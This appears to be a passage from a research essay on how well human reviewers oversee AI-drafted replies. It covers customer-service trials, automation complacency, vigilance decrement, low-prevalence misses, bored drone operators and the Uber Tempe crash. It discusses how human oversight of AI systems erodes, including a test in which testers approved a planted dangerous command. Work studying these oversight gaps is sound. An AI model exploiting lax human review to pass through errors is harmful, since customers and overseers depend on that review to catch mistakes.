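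At Alibaba, workers used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats. They sent it unedited in 17.1% and edited it first in 4.4%, so they changed only about one in five of the suggestions they used. Some workers never used the tool, and others used it in every chat. The recorded time workers took to decide on a suggestion averaged between six and eight seconds in each of the five performance groups, which is enough to read two lines but hardly enough to open an order and compare it with the policy.

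The low rate of use does not show that workers were checking carefully. A worker who ignored a suggestion may have read it and found a mistake, or may never have looked at it.

Over the four weeks, workers sent suggestions unedited more and more often, while the share of chats in which they edited one stayed roughly level. On balance, then, the additional unedited suggestions replaced openings that workers would earlier have written themselves, not suggestions they would have edited.

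### Trust, habit or complacency

Workers may have had good reasons to trust the tool more. They could see how customers responded to each suggestion, and may have learned that the tool was usually right. A wrong diagnosis also does fairly little harm, because customers know what they came for and can correct it. In an example that Ni and colleagues give, the issue counts as identified when the customer answers "Yes, please." A line that only asks the customer to confirm the problem rarely needs editing.

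Habit could also explain this trend. Clicking on a suggestion is easier than typing a reply, and these workers were still new to the job. They may have got used to clicking without forming any view of how accurate the suggestions were. Some may still have read every word before clicking.

Complacency could also explain the rise in unedited sending. If workers were checking less, unedited sending should have risen as much for wrong suggestions as for right ones, but if their trust was justified, it should have risen mostly for right ones. Ni and colleagues do not report weekly use separately for right and wrong suggestions, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

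Some evidence suggests that workers relied more on suggestions when they were busy or tired. In an anonymous survey five months after the Alibaba trial, 67% of 834 workers said they tended to follow suggestions at peak times, and only 9% said they did so when work was light. About a fifth of the respondents had worked there for over two years, so they cannot have been in the trial, which covered first-year workers. In the trial's own records, however, workers used the tool slightly less when they had more chats open.

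At the meal company, workers copied more suggestions as the day went on. The increase was about one percentage point for every 20 chats a worker had already handled that day. Zhang and Narayandas suggest fatigue as the cause, which is plausible, but customers who write late in the day may also ask easier questions.

Some evidence from the software company suggests that workers were doing more than pasting. The bot sometimes went down for minutes or hours, and during these outages workers still handled chats 15% to 25% faster than before they ever had it, a sign that they had not become dependent on it. The improvement was small if the outage came after one month with the bot and larger after three. It appeared only among workers who had followed many suggestions from the start, which fits with their having learned from them.

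These estimates are rough because outages were rare, and the chats during outages may have been unusual. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had no data on whether individual chats solved the customer's problem. The workers were faster without the bot, but that doesn't show that they were more accurate or that they would notice when the bot was wrong.

### Whether workers avoided wrong suggestions

Ni and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the suggestions. The closest they came was to compare the type of problem in each suggestion, such as a refund or an exchange, with the category the worker recorded at the end of the chat. Workers used the suggestion in 22.8% of chats where the two matched and in 19.1% where they did not. The gap was similarly small among the highest-rated and lowest-rated workers.

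These rates and the overall rate of 21.5% imply that the suggestion did not match in roughly 35% of all chats, and still in about 31% of the chats in which workers used a suggestion. If every mismatch was an error, workers filtered out very few of them.

However, many of the mismatches were probably harmless. Ni and colleagues sorted the suggestions by keyword and counted a vague line such as "How may I help you?" as a mismatch unless it was the customer's first contact, even though sending that line is not a mistake. Misclassified suggestions would also make workers look less selective than they were.

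But a match does not mean the suggestion was right. In the coat case, a suggestion to pay the full $120 and a suggestion to refuse it would both count as "refund". Workers also chose the category after seeing the suggestion. If the bot mistook an exchange for a refund and the worker believed it, the worker might record a refund, and the error would count as a match. The errors that workers accepted most completely are therefore the hardest to find in these data.

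### What the trials leave untested

None of the three trials planted wrong suggestions to see whether workers would catch them, and none counted how many wrong suggestions workers sent or stopped. They therefore give no estimate of how often workers catch wrong suggestions or spoil good drafts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the reasonable claim that giving workers the final say makes incorrect replies less likely to reach customers, but they did not test it.

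The trials also compared workers who had a bot with workers who did not. None randomised chats between workers with a bot and the bot alone, which is the comparison a company needs to choose between suggestion mode and autonomous mode. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes Alibaba's later trial of a bot that answers by itself, but workers were on call to take over, so that trial did not test autonomous mode either.

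A bot can improve a worker's results even if the worker checks nothing. Suppose a new worker gets 10% of replies wrong when writing alone, and the bot gets 5% wrong. If the worker sends every suggestion unread, the error rate halves and the chats get shorter. Suggestion mode would look successful in a trial that compared this worker with one who had no bot, even though the bot would have done just as well by itself.

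Workers in these trials spent only part of their time reviewing. Alibaba's tool suggested a couple of lines near the start of a chat, and the software company's bot made no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats. The workers still had to follow the conversation and write most of it, which probably kept them alert. A bot that drafts every reply takes away most of that work. Current models are also much better than GPT-3 or the model Alibaba used in early 2024, so a reviewer today may read many more good drafts before reaching a bad one.

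## Why people check less when a system is usually right

Over the weeks of the trial, Alibaba's workers sent more suggestions unedited, but the results could not show whether they had learned to trust the tool or had stopped checking its suggestions. Telling these two explanations apart requires a standard for how much checking is enough. Much of the research on that question comes from aviation and predates language models.

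### What counts as complacency

Researchers use "complacency" in a narrower sense than the everyday one of smugness or laziness. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and identified three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result, usually by missing a fault. The second element matters most because, without a standard, anyone who misses an error looks complacent afterwards.

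Suppose Ana and Ben review the bot's drafts at the clothes shop. Ana reads every draft. She also opens the order whenever a draft promises money or states a policy, and for one in ten of the rest. The bot drafts a reply telling a customer that her parcel will arrive on Thursday, but the courier has just changed the date to Monday. This isn't a draft for which Ana opens the order, so she reads it, finds nothing odd and sends it. Ben would send it without reading it. Either way, the customer waits at home on Thursday for nothing, and the company's records show the same click for both reviewers.

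If delivery dates are rarely wrong and a wrong one does little harm, Ana is checking at a reasonable rate. Occasional misses like hers are to be expected when people rely on a system that is usually right. Ben is complacent, unless the bot is so accurate and the stakes are so low that even reading the drafts would waste his time.

Ben may be a skilled reviewer and the hardest-working person on the desk, but have three other customers waiting for him. A third reviewer, Carla, might read every draft closely but not know that the courier's updates appear on a separate page. More checking won't help her until somebody tells her about that page. One way to tell their problems apart is to give each of them this draft, with nothing else to do, and ask whether the date is right. Ben will find the error, but Carla will still miss it.

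### The flight simulator experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

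The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes with the routine in charge, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than the others did.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This means they could recognise a failure when they looked for one, so the problem was where they directed their attention.

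The other tasks probably drew attention away because neglecting them had visible results. An aircraft drifts off course soon after its pilot stops steering, but nothing happens when the pilot stops watching a monitoring routine until the routine fails. Similarly, customers in other chats write again if a service worker ignores them, while skipping a look-up has no immediate effect except to save time. Alibaba's workers handled several chats at once, so their situation was more like that of the people who missed failures than that of the people who caught them.

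Some people in the constant-reliability group worked with an automated routine that missed many malfunctions. Complacency may therefore not require a high success rate, and a predictable one may be enough. This matters for a bot whose quality stays steady for months and then drops when the company changes a policy or replaces the model, because reviewers will have settled into a way of working that suited the old error rate.

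The experiment was small and carried no real risk of a crash. A faulty gauge is also easy to recognise once someone looks at it, whereas a reviewer can read a false delivery date attentively and still miss it. People with only one task did well, but that may not last through a long shift in which errors are rare. The finding that competing tasks matter has held up better. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from later experiments that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

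### Whether a missed fault proves complacency

In 2000, the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this reading of the evidence. A person with several displays can look at only one at a time, so even the best schedule of glances leaves gaps in which a fault can go unseen. A miss like Ana's therefore proves complacency only if the person looked less often than the best schedule requires, and experimenters had generally not worked out what that schedule was.

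The flight simulator experiment partly answers this objection because it compared groups that had the same displays and manual tasks. If people had simply divided their attention according to how often the routine failed, those with constantly low reliability would have had the most reason to watch it. Yet people with constant reliability were worse at detecting failures than people with changing reliability. Either the first group watched the routine too little, or the second watched it too much and neglected the flying. The second possibility would leave the objection unanswered.

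A better way to judge complacency is to work out the right amount of checking and compare it with what people do. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted this for a multi-task flight simulation. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. When the model was applied to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation were found to monitor less efficiently, which supports the claim that they monitored badly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency ought to make it worse as confidence grows. The paper therefore concluded that complacency did not fit as the explanation.

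Moray and Inagaki were right that counting missed faults is not enough to show that reviewers are complacent. Missed faults are a problem for a company whether its reviewers are complacent or just have too much to watch, but the remedies differ, because complacent reviewers need a reason to look and overloaded reviewers need fewer chats.

In the sampling model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. A service desk needs to set its own standard rather than apply that result, because checking a reply is worth more when errors are common. It could list the facts that each kind of draft depends on, such as the delivery date or the 30-day limit, and record whether the reviewer opened the page with those facts before approving. This would distinguish Ana from Ben, although a reviewer can open a page without reading it.

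The number of edits is a worse measure, because edits also fall when drafts improve. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports that physicians' average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after they began using AI to write documentation. The average also fell in a group without the AI, from 1.27 to 1.23, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Even a clear fall could have come from better drafts, less checking or both.

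### A check that pays for the company but not for the worker

How often a reviewer should check drafts depends on what a check costs and how much it saves. Suppose a check takes 36 seconds, which costs $0.20 at $20 an hour. It catches 80% of errors, and each error that reaches a customer costs the company $50. If a share e of drafts is wrong, a check saves an average of e × 0.8 × $50, or $40e. This exceeds the $0.20 cost of the check when e is above 0.5%.

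Suppose the worker bears only $2 of the $50, perhaps as a lower rating and an unpleasant follow-up chat, but bears the full $0.20 because the company pays a bonus for the number of chats handled. A check then saves the worker e × 0.8 × $2, or $1.60e, on average, which exceeds $0.20 only when e is above 12.5%.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Company's net gain from 1,000 checks | Worker's net gain from 1,000 checks |
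|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0 | −$192 |
| 2% | $600 | −$168 |
| 5% | $1,800 | −$120 |
| 12.5% | $4,800 | $0 |
| 15% | $5,800 | $40 |

At error rates between 0.5% and 12.5%, the company wants every draft checked, but the worker loses by checking. A rational worker will therefore skip the check, even while paying attention and judging the bot's reliability correctly. This is complacency if the company's stakes set the standard, though the worker is checking about the right amount given their own stakes. The company's standard is more sensible because customers and the company bear most of the harm, but scolding the worker for carelessness would misidentify the cause.

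Under these incentives, a better bot can make service worse. When 15% of drafts are wrong, workers check them all, and 30 wrong replies per 1,000 reach customers. If the company improves the bot until only 10% are wrong, checking is no longer worth it to the workers. They stop, and 100 wrong replies per 1,000 reach customers. The bot's error rate has to fall below 3% before customers get fewer wrong replies than they did with the original bot.

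Real workers won't all stop checking at the same point. Many care about customers or take pride in getting things right, which raises their stake above $2. Workers also don't know the error rate. They estimate it from the errors they notice, so a worker who has stopped checking may conclude that the bot makes almost none.

People who use language models by choice make a similar calculation. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes a participant who gave up using them to find research papers, because sifting out the invented ones would take "as much time or more" as finding the real ones. More generally, the study found that the tools saved time only if prompting, verifying and repairing together were quicker than the old way of working. Workers whose company tells them to review every draft can't give up the tool, so the easiest way left for them to save time is to check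 less.

Users also put more effort into checking when more is at stake. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 people in the German-speaking world, found that participants often verified output that mattered to them professionally or personally but typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. This resembles Ana's method, and it works if people can tell which answers matter. That is difficult for a service worker because a reply can be trivial to the person who sends it and important to the customer.

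### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) built a mathematical model of the same trade-off and tested it with professional recruiters. The AI in the experiment was a set of algorithms that predicted a score, and the study was done before chatbots became common.

In the model, an AI gives a recruiter a signal about whether a candidate is good or bad. The recruiter can accept the AI's signal or investigate, which costs C and always reveals the truth. The recruiter investigates only if the probability that the candidate is good, given the signal, is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, for example, the recruiter investigates any candidate whose probability of being good is between 10% and 90%.

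In the model, a recruiter with a useless AI is unsure about every candidate, so investigates them all and makes no mistakes. The recruiter also makes no mistakes with a perfect AI, because its verdicts are always right. With an AI in between, the recruiter accepts some verdicts that are probably but not certainly right, and some of those are wrong. The recruiter's accuracy therefore falls and then recovers as the AI improves. Dell'Acqua notes that the model exaggerates the fall, because real recruiters make mistakes even when they investigate.

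Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at an average of about $40 an hour, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged candidates' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters judged four applications alone, then eight with feedback on every decision, then 32 without feedback. The results come from those last 32. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to an AI that was 75% accurate, 85% accurate or always right, or to no AI. The instructions described the AI's accuracy. The figures below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and are approximate because they come from regression estimates.

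| AI help | Decisions that followed the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Always right | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

The clearest result is that recruiters spent about ten seconds longer on each application when they had the weaker AI. With the 85% AI, they spent about as long as recruiters who had none. "Falling asleep" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the weaker AI raised effort and the better one did not clearly reduce it below the unaided level. The extra time fell from about 12 seconds in the first half of the task to eight in the second. Recruiters in every group clicked on about the same number of sections per application, so the longer times may reflect more thinking rather than more searching.

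The evidence is weak for the often-repeated result that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but that difference was only borderline significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes a much larger gap. Recruiters who used the 85% accurate AI were right 74% of the time, less often than the AI would have been alone. Collins concludes that recruiters should not be involved in simple predictions like these. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions also described the AI's performance in different words. One group read that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some".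 Collins suspects that people barely react to the difference between 75% and 85%, and does not expect the difference in recruiters' accuracy to replicate, though the difference in time might.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many of the AI's errors recruiters caught. Recruiters overruled the 85% AI in about 26% of cases and ended up with 74% of decisions correct. This means that, per 1,000 applications, they corrected about 78 of its 150 errors and replaced about 184 of its 850 correct recommendations with wrong decisions. Catching about half of the errors suggests that they were still paying attention, and their accuracy fell below the AI's because they overruled so many correct recommendations. However, the same arithmetic implies that recruiters with the weaker AI caught 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time on their own,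 so these estimates may be well off.

The experiment suggests that people adjust their effort to how good they believe an AI is. But it gives little reason to expect that a service desk would do better with a worse bot, because customers would then depend on workers to catch many more errors.

### What changes as people gain experience with language models

People tend to think better of a chatbot as they use it more. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed users over repeated sessions, and in every condition they rated the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful. A better opinion of the chatbot can lead people to check its replies less, but the ratings alone don't show that they did.

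Programmers who use AI leave better records of what they do. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software. By default it has asked its user for permission before each action, so each request is something like a draft awaiting approval. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share is over 40%, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, a website of notes on AI.

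In *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, as published by The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic described the gradual rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". It added that some users may have wanted it from the start but been slow to change the default. Long-term users may also differ from people who tried the tool and left. Experienced users interrupted the tool more often than newer users, about 9% compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That could be a sensible use of attention, but a service desk that did the same would be moving from suggestion mode to supervised autonomy.

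A later experiment by Anthropic measured whether people catch errors. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in a special test environment. Partway through each session, the coding tool displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of a real one and asked for approval. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

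This is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of how checking a language model's work changes with exposure, and the drop is large, but it has some weaknesses as evidence of complacency. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often, which would make the late group more careless from the start. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Fatigue and the rarity of dangerous commands could each cause the same decline. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing these prompts with an automatic check in its own product.

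Data from ordinary use suggest that people check some kinds of request much more closely than others. The same users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for the work. Plans arrive less often and affect everything that follows, and users can object to one without knowing much about commands. These figures don't directly measure checking, since users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds, and most permission prompts are probably safe. Still, the contrast makes it unlikely that experience with a language model simply stops people from using their judgment.

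*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians nearly always needed to edit AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. Alibaba's workers, by contrast, sent most of the suggestions they used unchanged. The drafts for patients were longer, and a mistake could harm someone, so the task and the stakes may matter as much as how long somebody has used the tool.

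Some users may even get better at checking. *Learning from AVA* (2026) studied an AI system for policy and development research over five months. People who came back for several sessions reported saving 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week, more than people who used it once, and the study suggests that they developed routines for verifying its answers. But the savings are the users' own estimates, people who found the system useful were more likely to return, and returning users could also have saved time by checking less.

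*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has firmer evidence because it scored people's choices. Crowd workers with varying knowledge of French had to pick out the sentences a machine translation system got wrong. With experience, they became better at selecting only those sentences and came closer to the maximum reward. People who knew more French also formed a more accurate picture of the system's weaknesses. Customer service workers usually don't have a task built around finding errors or a reward for catching them, and a worker who approves a wrong draft may never hear from the customer again.

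## Boredom and missed errors when errors are rare

A reviewer who intends to check every draft and has time to do it can still miss most of the errors. Suppose Ana reviews 400 drafts in a seven-hour day and the bot gets one in a hundred wrong. She has four errors to find, about one every 105 minutes. Boredom, the vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect can each make her miss them, and people often confuse the three.

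When Ana is bored, she finds the drafts dull and would rather do something else, but she may still check them properly. The vigilance decrement is a decline in how many errors she catches over time. She catches most errors at nine o'clock and fewer by eleven, whether or not she feels bored. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It can happen while Ana is fresh and interested, once she has learned how seldom the bot is wrong. A break might reverse a vigilance decrement, but the low-prevalence effect can remain because errors are still just as rare.

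### How detection falls during a watch

During the Second World War, radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and highly motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed, according to the National Academies' *Workload Transition*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial in steps and reported the occasional double step.

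*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes a robust decline after the first half hour. It also reproduces results from three early laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one, the share of signals that people detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

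Thirty signals an hour is far more than Ana's four errors a day. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested a situation closer to hers, in which the automation failed only once. In 30-minute sessions, one group simultaneously steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and monitored its engines. Another group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual watching task.

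In the group with three tasks, more people detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. The same was true of the simple watching task. People who only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods, which fits the 1993 finding by Parasuraman and colleagues that people monitor efficiently when it is their only task. A decline within half an hour is common but not inevitable, even when there is only one failure to find. However, half an hour is a small part of a working day, and the engine monitors might have declined later.

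### Too little to do or too much

Researchers have two main explanations for the decline. The underload explanation is that watching is so monotonous that people withdraw their attention and respond without thinking. The overload explanation is that watching for a rare signal is hard work that uses up people's capacity for attention faster than they can restore it.

Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested the underload explanation by measuring how much mental work and stress people reported in two types of watching task. They favored the overload explanation. The measures leave some room for doubt, because people who report a heavy workload may be describing the effort of forcing themselves to keep looking at something dull.

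Neither monotony nor workload alone fits Molloy and Parasuraman's results well. Detection fell among people with three tasks, which monotony alone would not explain, and among people with the simple task, which workload alone would not explain. It held steady in the group with one fairly complex task. Mackworth's telephone call suggests underload, since taking a call is not much of a rest. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case and that several causes often operate at once.

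A company should give its customer service reviewers more varied work if they miss errors because they have too little to do, but fewer drafts if they have too much. Breaks make sense under either explanation.

### How rarity alone lowers the catch rate

Signal detection theory is a mathematical description of decisions based on uncertain evidence. It shows how a reviewer can miss more errors without becoming worse at recognising them.

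In a simple model, each draft has a score for how suspicious it looks to the reviewer. Good drafts average 0 and wrong drafts average 2. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some good drafts look odd and some wrong drafts look fine. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 2. It is unrelated to the d used earlier for the catch rate.

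The reviewer also needs a threshold, the level of suspicion at which they stop a draft. If they think stopping a good draft is as bad as sending a wrong one, the best threshold is the level at which a draft is equally likely to be good or wrong.

With these bell curves, a wrong draft is exp(2x − 2) times as likely as a good draft to have suspicion level x. But good drafts outnumber wrong ones by (1 − e)/e, where e is again the share of drafts that are wrong. The two balance when exp(2x − 2) = (1 − e)/e, so the best threshold is

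x = 1 + ½ ln((1 − e)/e).

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Best threshold | Catch rate | Wrong drafts sent per 1,000 | Good drafts stopped per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 9 | fewer than 1 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling correct drafts from wrong ones in every row. When errors are rare, though, even a fairly suspicious draft is probably fine, so it makes sense to send it. With one error per hundred drafts, review prevents about one wrong reply per 1,000 drafts, which is hardly better than approving everything unread. A reviewer who kept the threshold at 1.0 would catch about eight of the ten errors in those 1,000 drafts but would also stop 157 good drafts.

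The two mistakes are rarely equally bad. In the earlier example, a check costs $0.20, and an error that reaches a customer costs the company $50 and the worker $2. Suppose the reviewer checks every draft above the threshold, and the check always settles whether the draft is right. If 1% of drafts are wrong, the best threshold for the company catches about 93% of errors but requires checking about 290 good drafts per 1,000. The best threshold for the worker catches about 42% of errors and requires checking only about 14.

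The share of errors a reviewer catches also depends on sensitivity, d′. If better information raised d′ from 2 to 3, the reviewer who weights misses and false alarms equally would catch 49% of errors instead of 10% when one reply in a hundred is wrong. Carla, who didn't know about the courier's page, would gain more from learning about it than from being more suspicious.

### Whether people behave like the model

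In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew visual search researchers' attention to this problem, with airport baggage screening in mind. Laboratory experiments compare how often people miss the same kind of target when it is common and when it is rare. Rarity alone can raise the share of targets people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

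Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched when targets appeared in about half of trials with how they searched when targets appeared in at most 30%, usually between 2% and 5%. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift in threshold was not detectably smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and airport security officers, than among novices.

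The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies found larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons reported enough data to include. The effect is still very unlikely to be an artefact, because it appears so consistently across different tasks. But people in these experiments often catch 60% or 70% of rare targets, so the 10% in the table reflects its assumptions and is not a forecast for service workers.

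Some kinds of error are much rarer than errors in general. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, since players had little practice with them. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects wrong delivery dates every day could miss an invented login rule like the one Cursor's bot sent out, because they have never seen the bot invent a rule.

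Part of the vigilance decrement may also come from people adjusting to how rare signals are. People often begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, and become less willing to report one as they learn the true rate. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies in which this adjustment accounted for much of the decline. If so, a reviewer could start missing more errors during the first morning with a new bot without being tired.

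Researchers still disagree about whether people also lose sensitivity during a watch. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that they usually do. Critics replied in 2016 that many of the tasks were too easy to distinguish lower sensitivity from a higher threshold. If people raise almost no false alarms at the start, a higher threshold can only reduce correct detections, which looks like lower sensitivity in the statistics. The critics ran an experiment in which people looked for the names of four-legged animals, and included some names of other animals to provoke false alarms. The threshold still rose over time, but the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared when the critics compared only the two kinds of animal.

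Sensitivity has declined most often in fast tasks, where a new item appears at least every 2.5 seconds. Ana sees a draft about once a minute, so she more likely misses errors because her threshold for flagging them has risen or her mind has wandered.

### Haste, feedback and wandering minds

Some misses happen because people respond too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that they can correct many of their misses if they are allowed to change their last response. This explanation fits a service desk with a one-click send button, where a reviewer who has sent 90 replies in a row may send the next one and notice its false refund promise too late. But haste is probably not the whole explanation, because other attempts to reduce the tendency to miss rare targets have often failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence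 effect with probe trials*, which tests planted targets as a remedy, calls the effect particularly stubborn.

Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from this feedback that there was nothing to find, so they come to expect nothing. The shift did not appear in some recent experiments without feedback, including one on road hazards and one on identifying cancerous blood cells.

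Service workers seldom learn whether a draft they approved was right, so the low-prevalence effect could be weaker for them than in the laboratory. However, they do see customers accept one reply after another, which may also teach them that errors are rare. A lack of feedback can also have the opposite effect when people sort items into categories, because they start to include doubtful cases in a category as it becomes rare. A reviewer who hardly ever finds a false statement might begin to "correct" harmless wording. These edits would look diligent in the company's records but would do nothing about the false statements.

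*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) also makes the distinction between rarity and boredom less clear. Sixty people searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and on 50% for the other. After one in four screens, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else.

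People in the group with rare targets missed more of them, and their minds seem to have wandered more. Once Dewis and colleagues accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of targets did little to improve their predictions of who would miss one. They concluded that rarity makes people's minds wander, which causes most of the extra misses, and that it probably also has some direct effect.

This is plausible, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to overturn two decades of research on thresholds. People reported their own mind wandering, and the margins between the competing statistical models were often small. Participants also received no feedback, and threshold shifts tend to be smallest without it. But some of the apparent caution in older experiments may have been mind wandering, because someone who has stopped looking reports neither real targets nor false ones, much like someone with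 a very high threshold.

### Bored drone operators

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied boredom itself in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. They had people supervise simulated drones for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Each participant directed the searches of four drones, labelled the targets found as hostile or friendly, and ordered attacks on the hostile ones. The researchers filmed participants to see when they turned away from the screen.

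In the drone simulation described in MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, participants were distracted almost half the time on average. They checked their phones, read books or got up for snacks. Most also made extra work for themselves, interacting with the simulation 11% of the time when it needed input 5% of the time.

The best performer paid attention most of the time. The second best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. This person looked back at the screen at regular intervals, often enough to help when the automation needed it. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session. Reaction times generally became shorter over the four hours, even as people found it harder to keep their attention on the screen.

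These results show that a bored person can still supervise well if the system can tolerate delays. A drone that needs a new search area loses some time while its operator is distracted. In suggestion mode, a draft can also wait, though the delay may annoy the customer. But the drone operators only had to notice when the system needed input, whereas a service worker has to notice errors in drafts that look normal. A reviewer who pays attention only every few minutes can still approve faulty drafts in between.

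A follow-up experiment suggests that distraction varies greatly from group to group. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, describes nine students who each worked two four-hour sessions with their own laptops, phones and books at hand. The students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in an earlier study. Most scored low on a test of how easily people get bored, and the best performer in the sessions would win a $250 gift card.

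In one of the two sessions, the students heard chimes meant to bring their attention back to the screen. The chimes did not help overall, and they confused some students who were already paying attention. The most distracted student scored above average with the chimes and below average without them, but that is only one person. The best and worst performers were equally prone to boredom, so an employer could not have used the boredom test to identify the best one.

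### The test-car crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the operator paid to monitor it and take over if necessary failed to watch it.

The operator of an experimental autonomous car had been operating it for about 19 minutes when it hit a pedestrian, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the board, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The operator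 was looking down towards her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

A car travelling at that speed covers about 320 feet in 5.6 seconds. An attentive driver would probably have had some time to react, though a person might not have seen the pedestrian as early as the car's sensors did.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash, because she kept looking at her phone throughout the trip. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate ways to counter automation complacency. In testimony to the Senate, the board added that Arizona had not sufficiently supervised such tests, and that the pedestrian was impaired and had crossed outside a crosswalk.

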